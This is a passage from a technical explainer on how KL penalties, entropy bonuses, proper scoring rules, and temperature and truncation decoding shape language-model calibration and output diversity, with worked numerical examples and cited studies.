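The ordinary KL penalty is the case α = β. With a uniform reference, it raises each preference share to the power 1/β. Slocum and colleagues put typical values of β between 0.01 and 0.1, so the power is between 10 and 100. If 80% of raters prefer a reply, its odds are 4 to 1. At β = 0.1, those odds become 4¹⁰ to 1, and the reply gets 99.9999% of the probability. The near-tie of 51/49 becomes 60/40 at β = 0.1 and 98/2 at β = 0.01.

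Setting α = 1 restores 80/20, provided that the reference is neutral between the two replies. The next table gives the probability of the reply that 80% of raters prefer, first with a neutral reference and then with one that favours the other reply by 9 to 1:

| Entropy weight α | Reference weight β | Neutral reference | Reference 9 to 1 against |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 99.9999% | 99.999% |
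| 1 | 1 | 80% | 31% |
| 1 | 0.1 | 80% | 76% |
| 1 | 0 | 80% | 80% |

Raising the ordinary KL penalty to β = 1 therefore doesn't solve the problem, because the reference model's biases then count as much as the raters' preferences.

Xiao and colleagues reached the same entropy term by working backwards. They required the model to give each reply with probability proportional to exp(R(x)), which they call *preference matching*, and asked what the trainer would have to add to the reward. Let f(p) be the addition for a reply with probability p. The optimum requires R + f(p) + p · f′(p) to be equal for all replies, and preference matching requires R = log p plus a constant. Combining the two shows that the derivative of p · f(p) must be −log p plus a constant, and integrating gives

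f(p) = −log p + C₁ + C₂/p.

The last two terms don't affect the optimum, because their averages over the model's outputs don't depend on p. C₁ averages to itself, and C₂/p averages to C₂ times the number of possible replies. The remaining term, −log p, has a weight of exactly 1, and its average is the entropy. This result depends on the exponential in the Bradley–Terry model. If raters' choices depended on the reward differently, the trainer would need a different term.

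When Xiao and colleagues applied this objective directly, with no reference model, it failed badly on one of their two models. The perplexity of OPT-1.3B, a small open model, was 2,344, compared with about 7 under the ordinary KL penalty, and its text no longer read like human writing. They suggest this happened because there are so many possible replies, almost all of them gibberish, and the reward model never learned to score gibberish reliably. A rough calculation supports this explanation. Suppose a sensible 20-token reply has about 20 reasonable choices at each step, out of a vocabulary of 50,272. Gibberish replies then outnumber sensible ones by a factor of about e¹⁵⁷. Sensible replies would need a reward 157 points higher just to get half the probability, and no set of human comparisons could establish a gap that large.

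Their remedy applies the plain entropy term only to meaningful replies and penalises the rest heavily. Among meaningful replies, the optimum still matches the preferences. The KL divergence between the trained model and the reward model's preferences fell from 1.16 to 0.68 on OPT-1.3B and from 2.23 to 1.57 on Llama-2-7B. The improvement is clear, but both models were still some way from matching the preferences.

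### How far the KL penalty is to blame for collapse

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, argue that a model trained with a typical KL penalty loses variety because it is solving its problem correctly. In the optimal distribution, the log of the ratio between two outputs' probabilities is

log(p₀(x) / p₀(x′)) + (R(x) − R(x′)) / β.

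If the reference model gives two outputs equal probability and β is 0.001, reportedly a common value, a reward gap of 0.1 makes the better output e¹⁰⁰ (about 2.7 × 10⁴³) times as likely. An entropy bonus alone has the same problem at the same weight. If the rewards are equal, as they are for two correct answers under a checker, the second term is zero, so an answer that was 15 times as likely as another before training is still 15 times as likely at the optimum, whatever the value of β.

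They also trained a three-billion-parameter model to produce a random integer that was either 1 or 2, and gave both answers the same reward. In all but one of the ordinary runs, the model ended up giving a single answer, usually 1, which had been the more likely answer before training. The formula explains why training didn't even out the split, but it doesn't fully explain the collapse. At the optimum, the model would have kept its original ratio, and no run should have ended on 2. Chance is a likely cause, because with equal rewards and a weak penalty, very little pulls the split back once random sampling has pushed it to one side.

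Other researchers blame the loss of variety on the direction of the KL penalty. The usual version, KL(p ‖ p₀), has a reputation for concentrating on one mode. *The Choice of Divergence* (2026) calls alternative divergences a neglected way to prevent this loss. GX-Chen and colleagues reply that reversing the order, to KL(p₀ ‖ p), gives a different family of optimal distributions that can be just as concentrated. In that family, p(x) = β · p₀(x) / (Λ − R(x)), where Λ is the number that makes the probabilities sum to one.

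The 80/20 example suggests that both sides are partly right. With a neutral reference and β = 0.1, the reversed penalty gives the majority reply a probability of 96.5% instead of 99.9999%, so the choice of divergence greatly affects variety. But no single β makes the probabilities honest in every case, because the reversed penalty returns an 80/20 split only at β = 0.74 and a 90/10 split only at β = 0.49. Xiao and colleagues similarly conclude that switching to another divergence from the same broad family doesn't remove the bias.

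Some of the disagreement is about what counts as collapse. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (Juneja, Nathani and Wang, 2025) uses a KL penalty and an entropy bonus, partly to avoid mode collapse. The optimum under such terms gives every output that the reference model allows a probability above zero, but that probability can be so small, such as 10⁻⁴³, that nobody will ever see the output.

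All of these formulas describe the objective as written, but many training runs optimise something else. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) shows that common ways of estimating the KL penalty push the model in the wrong direction on average. One of them, which puts the simplest estimate directly into the loss, has no effect on average. RLHF Book's *Lecture 10* notes that some runs with verifiable rewards use no KL penalty. Without the penalty, the optimum is the single best output, or an arbitrary split between tied outputs, and any remaining variety comes from stopping training early or from how training proceeded.

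### Whether α = 1 is "a proper scoring rule"

Slocum and colleagues state that their method with α = 1 "is a proper scoring rule, weighted by a reference policy prior". This is literally true of the version that trains directly on pairs of replies, in the style of direct preference optimisation, rather than by reinforcement learning. The model's probabilities then imply a forecast of which reply the rater chose, and training grades this forecast with the log score. With α = 1 and no reference term, the forecast that x beats x′ is p(x) / (p(x) + p(x′)), so an honest forecast requires honest odds between the replies. With α = β = 0.1 and a neutral reference, the model can still forecast an honest 80%, but only by giving the replies odds of a million to one.

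The reinforcement-learning version isn't a scoring rule in the strict sense, because it requires a reward that already contains log q, while a scoring rule requires only the report and the outcome. It still shares the important property that the honest distribution is the unique optimum, provided three conditions hold.

The first assumption is that the Bradley–Terry model fits. With two replies it can fit any split, but with three it may not. Suppose raters are evenly divided between tea and coffee, and the model can suggest coffee in two equally good wordings. Raters then split 50/50 on every pair of replies, so all three replies get the same reward and each gets a third of the probability. The model suggests coffee two-thirds of the time, although only half the raters prefer it. For more than two replies, Slocum and colleagues rule out this problem by assuming that each reply's share of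 first choices is proportional to exp(R(x)). Real replies can be worded in many ways, so this assumption probably fails often.

The reference must also be neutral, or its weight must be close to zero. Even a weight of β = 0.1 can have a large effect, because differences in log-probability add up over a long reply. Suppose the reference model's log-probabilities per token are 0.5 higher on average for one 100-token reply than for another. The first reply is then e⁵⁰ times as likely under the reference model. With α = 1 and β = 0.1, this multiplies the first reply's odds by e⁵, or about 148, which would cut the other reply's share from 80% to under 3%.

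Finally, the target has to be preferences, not facts. Suppose ten raters judge a factual question with two possible answers that are equally likely beforehand. Each rater independently has an 80% chance of being right, and eight choose A. The odds that A is true are then 4⁶ to 1, or 4,096 to 1, but a model that matched the raters would give A a probability of only 80%. If the raters shared a misconception, 80% might instead be far too high. Xiao and colleagues accept this limit and ask for preference matching only on prompts without a single correct answer.

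Slocum and colleagues got the best results with α between β and 1. They suggest that some of the disagreement in their data was noise, in which case giving the majority extra weight works like taking a vote. That is a good reason to sharpen the distribution, but the right amount depends on how many raters there are and how reliable they are. A trainer who picks α for text quality has no reason to expect the model's probabilities to match either people's preferences or the truth.

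### Why a reward for correct answers has no honest entropy weight

If a verifiable reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, the expected reward for answering x is q(x), the probability that x is correct given the model's information, and not log q(x). With an entropy bonus of weight λ, the optimal probability of answering x, p(x), is proportional to exp(q(x)/λ).

For two possible answers, the log odds of the optimal p are (2q − 1)/λ. These equal the honest log odds only if

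λ = (2q − 1) / ln(q / (1 − q)).

A belief of 0.9 needs λ of about 0.36, and a belief of 0.6 needs about 0.49. Any fixed weight gets most beliefs wrong:

| Weight λ | Belief 0.6 | Belief 0.7 | Belief 0.9 | Belief 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.881 | 0.982 | 0.9997 | 0.9999 |
| 0.364 | 0.634 | 0.750 | 0.900 | 0.937 |
| 0.493 | 0.600 | 0.692 | 0.835 | 0.879 |
| 1 | 0.550 | 0.599 | 0.690 | 0.727 |

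At λ = 0.364, the model is overconfident when it leans slightly towards an answer and underconfident when it is nearly sure.

Setting a separate weight for each question wouldn't help much either. If three answers have probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the right ratio between the first two requires λ = 0.43, while the right ratio between the last two requires λ = 0.18. The effect of λ also depends on the number of possible answers. If one answer has probability 1, a model trained with λ = 0.364 gives it 94% when there is one alternative but only 24% when there are 49.

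A KL penalty doesn't fix this, even if the reference model is honest. The optimum is then proportional to q(x) · exp(q(x)/β), which always exaggerates the model's beliefs. A belief of 90% becomes 95% at β = 1 and 99.996% at β = 0.1. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) likewise predicts that a 0/1 reward makes models overconfident when they choose among a fixed set of options.

### The Brier score as hits minus collisions

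There is a variety term that makes a correctness reward honest, and the Brier score already contains it. If y is the correct answer, the score is

2p(y) − Σₓ p(x)².

The last sum is the *collision probability*, the chance that two independent outputs to the same prompt coincide. *Continuous Autoregressive Language Models* (2025) uses this fact to estimate the score from two samples, a and b, without reading any probabilities:

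1[a = y] + 1[b = y] − 1[a = b],

where 1[…] is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. If exactly one sample is right, the pair earns 1 point. If both are right, it still earns 1, because the point for the second hit pays for the collision. Two different wrong answers earn 0, and the same wrong answer twice costs a point. A model that believes A with probability 0.9 and always answers A averages 0.8, since it gains a point nine times in ten and loses one otherwise. If it answers A 90% of the time, it averages 0.82, and no other frequency does better.

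The collision penalty must have exactly this weight for the objective to reward honest probabilities. Suppose there are two answers and the model believes one of them has probability q. If the trainer multiplies the penalty by c, the best report for that answer is 0.5 + (q − 0.5)/c, limited to the range from 0 to 1. Doubling the penalty turns a belief of 0.9 into a report of 0.7, and reducing it by a fifth turns 0.9 into 1. With K possible answers and c above 1, the best report blends the belief with the uniform distribution, using the same formula as label smoothing with ε = 1 − 1/c. Doubling the penalty is therefore equivalent to label smoothing with ε = 0.5, far more than the 0.1 in the earlier examples.

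The proof in the previous section shows that the collision penalty is the only term, up to a constant, that depends on the report alone and makes the correctness reward strictly proper. An entropy term of any weight therefore cannot replace it.

This gives trainers who already use a diversity reward a target weight for it. Suppose they draw n answers to each question, award one point for each correct answer, and deduct a fixed amount for each matching pair. The honest deduction is 1/(n − 1) points per pair, or one-seventh of a point for eight answers. *this-that-model-1.0* (2026) trains a decision model on the same expected Brier score, using several draws and one observed outcome, and notes that averaging over more draws reduces noise without adding bias.

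If the trainer can read the probability of an answer directly, one sample is enough. *Narrow Decision Models* describes a reward of 1 − p(a) for a correct answer a and −p(a) for a wrong one, where the trainer treats p(a) as a fixed number when updating the model. The average update is

Σₐ p(a) · (1[a = y] − p(a)) · ∇log p(a) = ½ · ∇(2p(y) − Σₐ p(a)²),

which is half the gradient of the Brier score. A model that believes A with probability 0.9 and also answers A with probability 0.9 earns zero on average from either answer, so nothing pushes it to change. If it gives A only 0.8, answering A earns 0.1 on average and answering B loses 0.1, so training moves it towards A. This version suits models that pick from a list of options. A model that reasons before it answers has no readable overall probability for the answer, but the two-sample version still works.

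An honest optimum doesn't guarantee good calibration on new questions. In *SanSi*, Gan, Lee and Kang (2026) trained a model that passes its input through the same layers up to eight times. They scored its probabilities after every pass with the sum of the log and Brier scores, both of which are proper. On test questions, the model's expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.082 after three passes and 0.093 after eight. The model's confidence kept rising after its answers had settled.

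### Answers that are only partly alike

Exact matching works better for short answers than long ones. Two long replies are almost never identical, so the model would get hardly any hits or collisions to learn from. *Continuous Autoregressive Language Models* therefore counts matches only on stretches of one to four tokens when it uses the Brier score to evaluate text. The resulting measure closely tracks ordinary log loss, with a correlation of −0.966 across models and stages of training.

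The *energy score* replaces matches with distances. Estimated from two samples a and b, it is

|a − b| − |a − y| − |b − y|,

where a, b and y are now numbers or lists of numbers. The first term rewards variety and the other two reward closeness to the actual outcome. If the distance is 0 for identical answers and 1 for all others, this is exactly the hits-minus-collisions formula minus 1.

For example, suppose tomorrow's temperature is equally likely to be 10 or 20 degrees. A forecaster who always says 15 scores −10 on average, as does one who always says 10. A forecaster who says 10 half the time and 20 half the time scores −5 on average, because the score rewards distance between samples, and these samples are often 10 degrees apart. The score remains strictly proper if the trainer raises every distance to the same power, above 0 and below 2. With squared distances, the constant forecast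 of 15 would tie with the honest one, because the score would depend only on the forecast's average.

Researchers use the energy score mainly for models that generate vectors (lists of numbers) and assign no explicit probabilities to them. *Continuous Visual Autoregressive Generation via Score Maximization* (2025) applies it to images. *Continuous Autoregressive Language Models* applies it to text. Its model predicts one vector that stands for four tokens, and the score compares eight sampled vectors with the target at each step.

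For longer text, a trainer would have to choose a way of turning replies into vectors, and the score can reward honest probabilities only for differences that the vectors capture. If "the drug is safe" and "the drug is not safe" have similar vectors, a model that splits probability between them very inaccurately receives almost no penalty.

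## What do temperature and truncation do to a model's probabilities?

Developers and users can also add variety after training by changing the *decoding rule*, which reshapes the model's next-token distribution and draws each token from the result. The model stays the same, so its own token probabilities can be honest even when the frequencies of its answers are not.

Suppose a model considers five tokens after "the cat sat on the", and the last of them, "of", would be a mistake. Common rules change the probabilities as follows:

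| Token | Model | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 2 | Top-k (k = 2) | Top-p (p = 0.8) | Min-p (0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mat | 50% | 73% | 35% | 67% | 56% | 52% |
| floor | 25% | 18% | 25% | 33% | 28% | 26% |
| couch | 15% | 7% | 19% | 0 | 17% | 16% |
| roof | 6% | 1% | 12% | 0 | 0 | 6% |
| of | 4% | 0.5% | 10% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

*Temperature* T raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to one. At T = 2 this means taking square roots, which helps unlikely tokens most. *Top-k* keeps the k most likely tokens. *Top-p* keeps the most likely tokens, in order, until their total probability reaches p. "Mat" and "floor" total only 75%, so it keeps "couch" too. *Turning Up the Heat* (Nguyen, Baker and colleagues, 2024) proposed *min-p*, which keeps every token that has at least a set fraction of the top token's probability. Here the fraction is a tenth and the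 top token has 50%, so the threshold is 5%. Top-k, top-p and min-p are all *truncation* rules. They delete tokens and rescale the rest, so the ratios among the remaining tokens don't change.

Suppose the original distribution matched how people continue the sentence, typos included. Temperature 2 then lowers the expected Brier score by 0.032, while min-p lowers it by only 0.002. But min-p's expected log score is infinitely bad, because 4% of the time people write a token that min-p gives zero probability.

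Programs usually apply temperature before truncation, so a cut-off that works at one temperature may fail at another. Min-p with fraction b, applied after temperature T, keeps every token whose original probability was at least b^T times the top token's. At T = 2, a fraction of 0.1 therefore keeps every token that was originally at least 0.01 times as probable as the top token, including "of".

Nguyen and colleagues illustrate min-p with a sentence explaining that a rainbow results from the dispersion of "light". The model gives "light" a probability of 98.3%. Raising the temperature to 3 cuts this to 34.4%, and min-p brings it back to 80.9%, with the rest on "sunlight". The text stays sensible, but "light" still appears much less often than the model's own probability implies. On school mathematics problems at temperature 1.5, a seven-billion-parameter model scored 18.4% with min-p and under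 1% with top-p. At temperature 0.7, the two rules scored 35% and 36%. *Min-p, Max Exaggeration* (2025) disputes the case for min-p.

*Min-k Sampling* (2026) proposes a truncation rule whose cut-off does not depend on the temperature. At temperature 10, an AI judge still preferred creative writing produced with this rule in 52.8% of comparisons. But readable text can come from very distorted probabilities. If a rule kept only "mat", "floor" and "couch" at that temperature, it would draw them 35%, 33% and 31% of the time, instead of the 56%, 28% and 17% implied by the model's own odds.

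### The same temperature can correct one model and distort another

Suppose a model answers yes/no questions, always gives its answer a probability of 90%, and is right 75% of the time. Setting the temperature to 2 takes the square root of the odds, which turns 9 to 1 into 3 to 1, or 75%, so the model is now calibrated. If the model were right 90% of the time instead, the same setting would make it underconfident by 15 percentage points.

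To improve calibration, an engineer fits the temperature to held-out questions with known answers, choosing the value with the lowest log loss (the negative of the log score). Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, work out what this achieves. With β = 1/T, the slope of the average log loss L is

dL/dβ = (1/β) · (observed log loss − expected log loss).

The expected log loss is the average loss the model would have if its probabilities were right, which equals the average entropy of its distributions. At the temperature that minimizes the observed log loss, the slope of that loss is zero, so the observed and expected losses match. For the first model above, the observed loss at T = 1 is 0.655 and the expected loss is 0.325. At T = 2, both are 0.562.

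Mattei and Loureiro prove that the best temperature is unique if at least one of the model's top answers on the held-out questions is wrong. If all are right, the best temperature is zero, so a small sample that the model happens to get entirely right would make it completely certain. One safeguard is to forbid temperatures below 1.

A single temperature also can't fix every kind of calibration error. If a model is overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, it needs a temperature above 1 for the hard questions and below 1 for the easy ones. A single fitted temperature can make average confidence match average accuracy across all the questions while leaving both groups miscalibrated.

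People who raise the temperature for variety usually judge the setting by how the text reads, without checking it against outcomes. If the model's next-token frequencies were honest at T = 1, any other temperature makes them dishonest. However, Mattei and Loureiro prove that among all distributions with a given entropy, the tempered one has the smallest KL divergence from the original. By this measure, temperature is the least disruptive way to add a given amount of entropy to a single token's distribution.

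### Temperature on tokens and temperature on answers

This guarantee doesn't carry over to answers of several tokens. Suppose someone asks for an American city. The model starts with "New" 40% of the time and always continues with "York". It starts with "San" 60% of the time and continues with "Francisco" or "Diego" equally often. Ordinary decoding applies the temperature to each token in turn. One could instead apply it to the probabilities of the three complete answers:

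| Answer | Model | Each token, T = 0.5 | Whole answer, T = 0.5 | Each token, T = 2 | Whole answer, T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York | 40% | 30.8% | 47.1% | 44.9% | 36.6% |
| San Francisco | 30% | 34.6% | 26.5% | 27.5% | 31.7% |
| San Diego | 30% | 34.6% | 26.5% | 27.5% | 31.7% |

Lowering the temperature at each token turns the model's most likely answer into its least likely one. Raising it makes the originally most likely answer even more likely, and the entropy of the answers falls from 1.089 to 1.070. Mattei and Loureiro likewise challenge the common claim that a higher temperature always makes generated text more diverse.

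The example adapts one from *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025), which calls it a common misconception that the two operations are the same. The algebra in *Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling for Training-Free LLM Reasoning* (2026) shows that the difference comes from the rescaling. At T = 0.5 both methods square the probabilities, but per-token decoding then divides by a separate total at every step, and this total depends on the tokens so far. The total is 1 after "New" and 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5 after "San", and dividing by 0.5 doubles the score of both San cities. *Long Horizon Temperature Scaling* (2023) calls per-token temperature "myopic" and points out that even as T approaches zero it may miss the most probable text, as it would here by always starting with "San".

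Training with an entropy bonus on complete outputs produces whole-answer temperature. This is hard to apply during decoding because the right probability for the next token depends on every possible continuation. Karan and Du approximate it by repeatedly rewriting the text from a random point and accepting or rejecting the new version according to its probability. *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) looks for an approximation that needs less compute.

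Anyone undoing a known temperature therefore has to do it token by token. Raising the answer frequencies to a power would give the wrong result.

### Does a model's entropy match its loss over long texts?

Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, study what happens as generated text gets longer. They use a property that Braverman and colleagues introduced in 2020. A model p is *entropy calibrated* if the entropy of the text it generates equals its log loss on human text:

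E[−log p(y)] for y drawn from p = E[−log p(y)] for y drawn from human writing.

Text becomes incoherent when its entropy is too high and repetitive when it is too low. In samples from a 14-billion-parameter model, the lowest-entropy passages included a long numbered list of tropical storms, and the highest-entropy ones included broken fragments of code.

A model that matches human writing exactly always passes this test, because both sides then average over the same texts. A model that picks every token uniformly at random also passes, because all texts of a given length then have the same probability and the averages agree. Cao and colleagues therefore look for a way to correct the entropy without raising the log loss.

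Existing models fail the test because errors build up. A model is trained to continue human text, but when it generates, it continues its own text, so an odd token makes the context unfamiliar and the next distribution is likely to be worse. Cao and colleagues capture this in a simplified setting, where a model derails whenever it produces a token that it saw only once in training. Word frequencies roughly follow a power law, in which the i-th most common word has a frequency proportional to 1/i^α. After m training tokens, the chance of derailing at each step is proportional to m^(1/α − 1). If α is close to 1, as it is for ordinary prose, the exponent is close to zero, so more data hardly helps, because there are always new rare words that the model has seen only once.

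They then tested 19 base models from four families, with about 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. Each model continued 5,000 human-written openings per dataset, for up to 1,024 tokens. The *scaling exponent* describes how the gap between entropy and log loss changes with model size:

| Dataset | Power-law exponent α | Predicted scaling exponent | Llama 2 and Pythia | Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
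| Wikipedia articles | 0.918 | 0.09 | about 0 | about −0.13 |
| Stories | 1.114 | −0.10 | about 0 | about −0.13 |
| Competition code | 1.5 | −0.33 | about −0.2 | about −0.35 |

Cao and colleagues summarize this with exponents of about −0.05 for text and −0.3 for code. Cutting the gap tenfold would therefore take a model about 2,000 times larger for code and 10²⁰ times larger for text, so scale alone won't fix the problem for prose. The match with the simplified setting is suggestive, but three datasets are too few to establish it. The newer model families also did better than the older ones, and Cao and colleagues suspect this is because developers had changed the training data. If so, better data might fix the problem even where scale alone won't.

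Entropy per token rose as the generated text grew longer, while log loss on human text stayed flat or fell slightly. Fitting an ordinary temperature to the log loss wouldn't remove this gap. The condition Mattei and Loureiro derive compares loss and entropy after the same human-written openings, but the gap arises when the model continues its own text.

In practice, people lower the temperature. Cao and colleagues tried settings from 0.95 down to 0.8 and found that cooling reduced entropy but raised log loss. The temperature that closed the gap between the two was similar for small and large models. Instruction tuning also reduced entropy and raised log loss in most model families, and it pushed the largest models' entropy below their log loss. In Llama 3, however, tuning seemed to widen the gap. Cao and colleagues suspect a fault in how those models' text was split into tokens.

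Log loss is a proper score, so the increase means that the cooled and tuned models predicted human text less well, even though their entropy calibration improved.

### Correcting entropy without a worse log loss

Whole-text temperature would avoid this trade-off. The slope formula from the held-out questions also applies when each "answer" is a complete text. At the best whole-text temperature, log loss equals entropy. Log loss also can't be higher there than at T = 1, because T = 1 was an option. But computing whole-text temperature requires a sum over every possible text.

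Cao and colleagues replace that sum with a forecast. Let F(v) be the entropy of everything the adjusted model would write after token v, which they call the *future entropy*. The adjusted probability of v is proportional to

p(v)^(1 + a) · exp(−a · F(v)),

where a sets the strength of the correction. With a = 0 nothing changes. With a positive, the rule sharpens the distribution and also penalises tokens that lead to very uncertain continuations.

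In the city example, the future entropy is 0 after "New" and ln 2 after "San", since two equally likely cities follow "San". With a = 1, the scores are 0.4² · 1 = 0.16 for "New" and 0.6² · 0.5 = 0.18 for "San". New York then gets 0.16 / 0.34, or 47.1%, exactly the same probability as when a temperature of 0.5 is applied to whole answers. In general, the two methods match only approximately.

The procedure works backwards from the last token. At each position it

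- chooses the value of a that gives the lowest log loss on human text;
- samples many continuations from the adjusted model to measure future entropy;
- trains a predictor of that entropy for the position before.

If every predictor has an average error of at most δ, and the search for each a stops when the slope of the loss is at most ε, the theorem guarantees that for texts of T tokens

|entropy − log loss| ≤ 2Tδ + Σₜ (1 + aₜ) · ε,

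and that the log loss is no higher than before.

The proof assumes that some efficient algorithm can learn to predict future entropy accurately on new text. Cao and colleagues find this plausible, because the target is a single bounded number and neural networks fit such targets well, but they haven't tested it. The larger obstacle is computation, because the procedure needs a separate predictor for each combination of position and vocabulary token. With 1,024 positions and 50,000 tokens, that is about 51 million predictors, each with its own training set of sampled continuations. The theorem shows that entropy can be improved without worsening log loss, but nobody can run the procedure as written. Cao and colleagues suggest looking only a few tokens ahead as a rougher substitute.

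### Why heat moves probability into invalid text

Vocabularies are large, and in most contexts nearly all tokens are wrong. Suppose ten acceptable tokens share 99% of the probability equally, and 50,000 unacceptable ones share the remaining 1%. Each unacceptable token is very unlikely, but raising the temperature increases the probabilities of the least likely tokens by the largest factor, and across 50,000 tokens these increases can add up to a lot.

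| Temperature | Share of invalid tokens | Chance that 20 tokens in a row are valid |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 82% |
| 1.2 | 8% | 18% |
| 1.5 | 44% | under 0.001% |
| 2 | 88% | practically zero |

The heat adds no variety among the ten good tokens, which were already equally likely.

Real distributions have a similar shape. *Improving Diversity in Language Models* (Verine, Le Bronnec and colleagues, 2025) used a strong model to estimate how many tokens are plausible at each step. The tokens that made up 90% of the probability were 0.03% of the vocabulary for competition code and 3.9% for stories.

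*Sampling More, Getting Less* (Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of calibration. A model has *order calibration* if it never ranks an invalid token above a valid one. It has *shape calibration* if each token's probability is proportional to the number of valid answers that begin with the text so far plus that token. Multiplying these probabilities across all the tokens in a valid answer gives one divided by the number of valid answers, so a shape-calibrated model gives every valid answer the same probability.

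Researchers tested a model's ranking of next tokens by forcing it to continue from each of many candidates and then finish the text with its most likely words. Another model judged the results. For a story that began with "In", the top-ranked token, "2045", led to a good story. So did "ebriated" at rank 507, which made "Inebriated", and "Darth" at rank 35,007. The judge marked down the continuations from the token at rank 208, which made "Ineeded", and the one at rank 508, which made a foreign word. Because the good and bad continuations are mixed throughout this ranking, no cut-off can keep all the good ones and drop all the bad ones.

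For each cut-off, they measured *precision*, the share of kept tokens that are valid, and *recall*, the share of valid continuations that remain reachable. They followed the branches three tokens deep, with 100 candidates at each step, and allowed a different cut-off at every branch. Even the best cut-offs lost recall to gain precision, and the trade-off grew worse with depth. The paper covers 14 models. In its comparison of model sizes, larger models did slightly better overall, but their recall at 80% precision stayed low and didn't rise steadily with size.

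The judge's labels are approximate. They matched human labels on about 81% of 100 test cases, and a different judge model agreed with the first on 73%. A token can also count as valid because the model found a way to continue from an odd opening, such as "In Darth Vader's castle", and few users would miss stories that begin that way. The measured loss of recall may therefore overstate the loss of variety that people care about. Still, when the researchers sampled only tokens labelled valid for the first two steps, a measure of variety in meaning reached 0.40, compared with 0.33 for the best ordinary rule. The spread across tests was about 0.15, so the gain is uncertain.

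### How small losses compound

Precision and recall multiply from step to step, so small losses at each token become large ones over a whole text. Suppose that at 100 positions, any cut-off that keeps precision above 99% must discard at least 10% of the valid continuations. If 80% of complete texts must be valid, at most 22 positions can have a precision below 99%, because 0.99²² is about 0.80. Recall falls by at least a tenth at each of the other 78 or so, leaving at most about 0.03% of the valid texts reachable. Banayeeanzade and colleagues prove more generally that, for a fixed standard of validity, the reachable share shrinks exponentially with the number of positions that have such a trade-off.

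The theorem is about whether a text is reachable, regardless of its probability, and it covers only rules that cut a ranked list. It would not apply to a decoder that could recognise invalid tokens by other means.

A second theorem concerns the shape of the distribution and applies even when every valid token ranks above every invalid one. It assumes that probability falls by a constant factor from each rank to the next. Suppose only the first two tokens are valid. To keep the invalid share at 1%, each token must be ten times as likely as the next, so the two valid tokens split their probability 91 to 9. The effective number of options is then 1.36 instead of 2, or 68% of the maximum. After ten such steps, the effective number of valid texts is 2% of the maximum. A higher temperature would make the split more even but give invalid tokens more probability.

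Using tests with known answers, the researchers separated errors in ranking tokens from errors in placing the cut-off. They asked an eight-billion-parameter Llama model for a random US state and set the cut-off using the number of valid tokens at each step, but not which tokens they were. With a suitable temperature, this method achieved full validity and full variety. The model had ranked the states correctly, and the ordinary rules failed only because they put the cut-off in the wrong place. The same method fell short on random numbers that had to satisfy a condition on their sum, which showed that the ranking was also wrong in that task.

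### How these properties relate to honest probabilities

Banayeeanzade and colleagues note that their use of "calibration" is not directly related to research on models' confidence. Order, shape and entropy calibration are also different requirements. Suppose that 20% of people asked to name a US state say California. A model that matches what people write should give California 20%, while shape calibration requires 2%, the same as for every other state. Order calibration allows either figure, or 90%, as long as no wrong answer is more probable than a state. A model that matches human text might fail order calibration if people write the misspelling "Californa" more often than "Delaware".

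The difference is larger for factual questions. If the evidence available to a model supports Canberra at 70% and Sydney at 30%, those are its honest probabilities. Only Canberra is valid, so shape calibration requires giving it 100%, which the model could justify only with better information. If the evidence favoured Sydney, honest probabilities would fail order calibration too. Both properties therefore depend on the quality of the model's information as well as on how its probabilities reflect that information. They suit requests with many equally good answers, where the user wants an even spread and nobody reads the frequencies as chances of being right.

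Entropy calibration is closer to honesty, since every model whose probabilities are honest about human text is entropy-calibrated. But it compares only two averages, and the random-token model shows that a match between them can mean little unless the log loss is also low.

### Training for coverage before adjusting the temperature

Verine and colleagues argue that temperature can't supply variety that training has left out. They apply precision and recall to whole texts, where precision is the share of generated text that is plausible and recall is the share of human-like text that the model covers. In their analysis, raising the temperature may increase recall at first, but recall then falls as invalid tokens dominate. Recall followed this pattern on a toy arithmetic task. On stories and competition code, it rose little or not at all before declining.

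They propose training for recall first, then lowering the temperature if precision matters more. One of their losses multiplies the usual log loss on each token x by p(x)^(1 − α), treating that weight as a constant during the update. With α above 1, tokens to which the model assigns low probability count for more. Training a one-billion-parameter model on stories with this loss and α = 1.4 raised recall from 8.9 to 11.9 but lowered precision from 81.4 to 54.2. Another of their losses raised recall to 12.6 and left precision almost unchanged at 81.3.

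A fairer comparison runs the ordinary model at its best temperature. On simple programming problems, the ordinary model reached its highest recall, 0.47, at temperature 1.6, with a precision of 0.20. The α = 1.4 model had a recall of 0.50 and a precision of 0.21 without any temperature change. These results support the argument, but the gain is small, and Verine and colleagues report that their losses can make training less stable.

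The new losses are also improper. For the α loss, training settles where q(x) · p(x)^(1 − α) is proportional to p(x), with q the true distribution of the next token. This gives

p(x) proportional to q(x)^(1/α),

which is the true distribution at temperature α. With α = 1.4, a true 80/20 split becomes 73/27. A perfect model trained with this loss would be no different from an honest model heated to 1.4, and cooling it to 1/1.4, or about 0.71, would make its next-token probabilities honest again. Any advantage over ordinary training must therefore come from the limits of real models, which can't fit every token equally well and, under this loss, put more of their effort into the rare ones.

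## Does training that narrows or widens outputs change calibration?

In most experiments, training that concentrates a model's outputs also makes it more overconfident, and some training that spreads them out again improves its calibration. These results are consistent with the proof that a variety bonus distorts honest probabilities. The proof concerns a bonus added to a proper score, while most of these models had already learned from objectives that push probabilities towards certainty.

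### Early evidence from preference training

Researchers first saw calibration worsen in models trained on human preferences. *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (Sahoo, 2026) traces this finding to Kadavath and colleagues (2022), among others. *Beyond Reverse KL* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) credits OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 with showing that reinforcement learning from human feedback made a model less calibrated.

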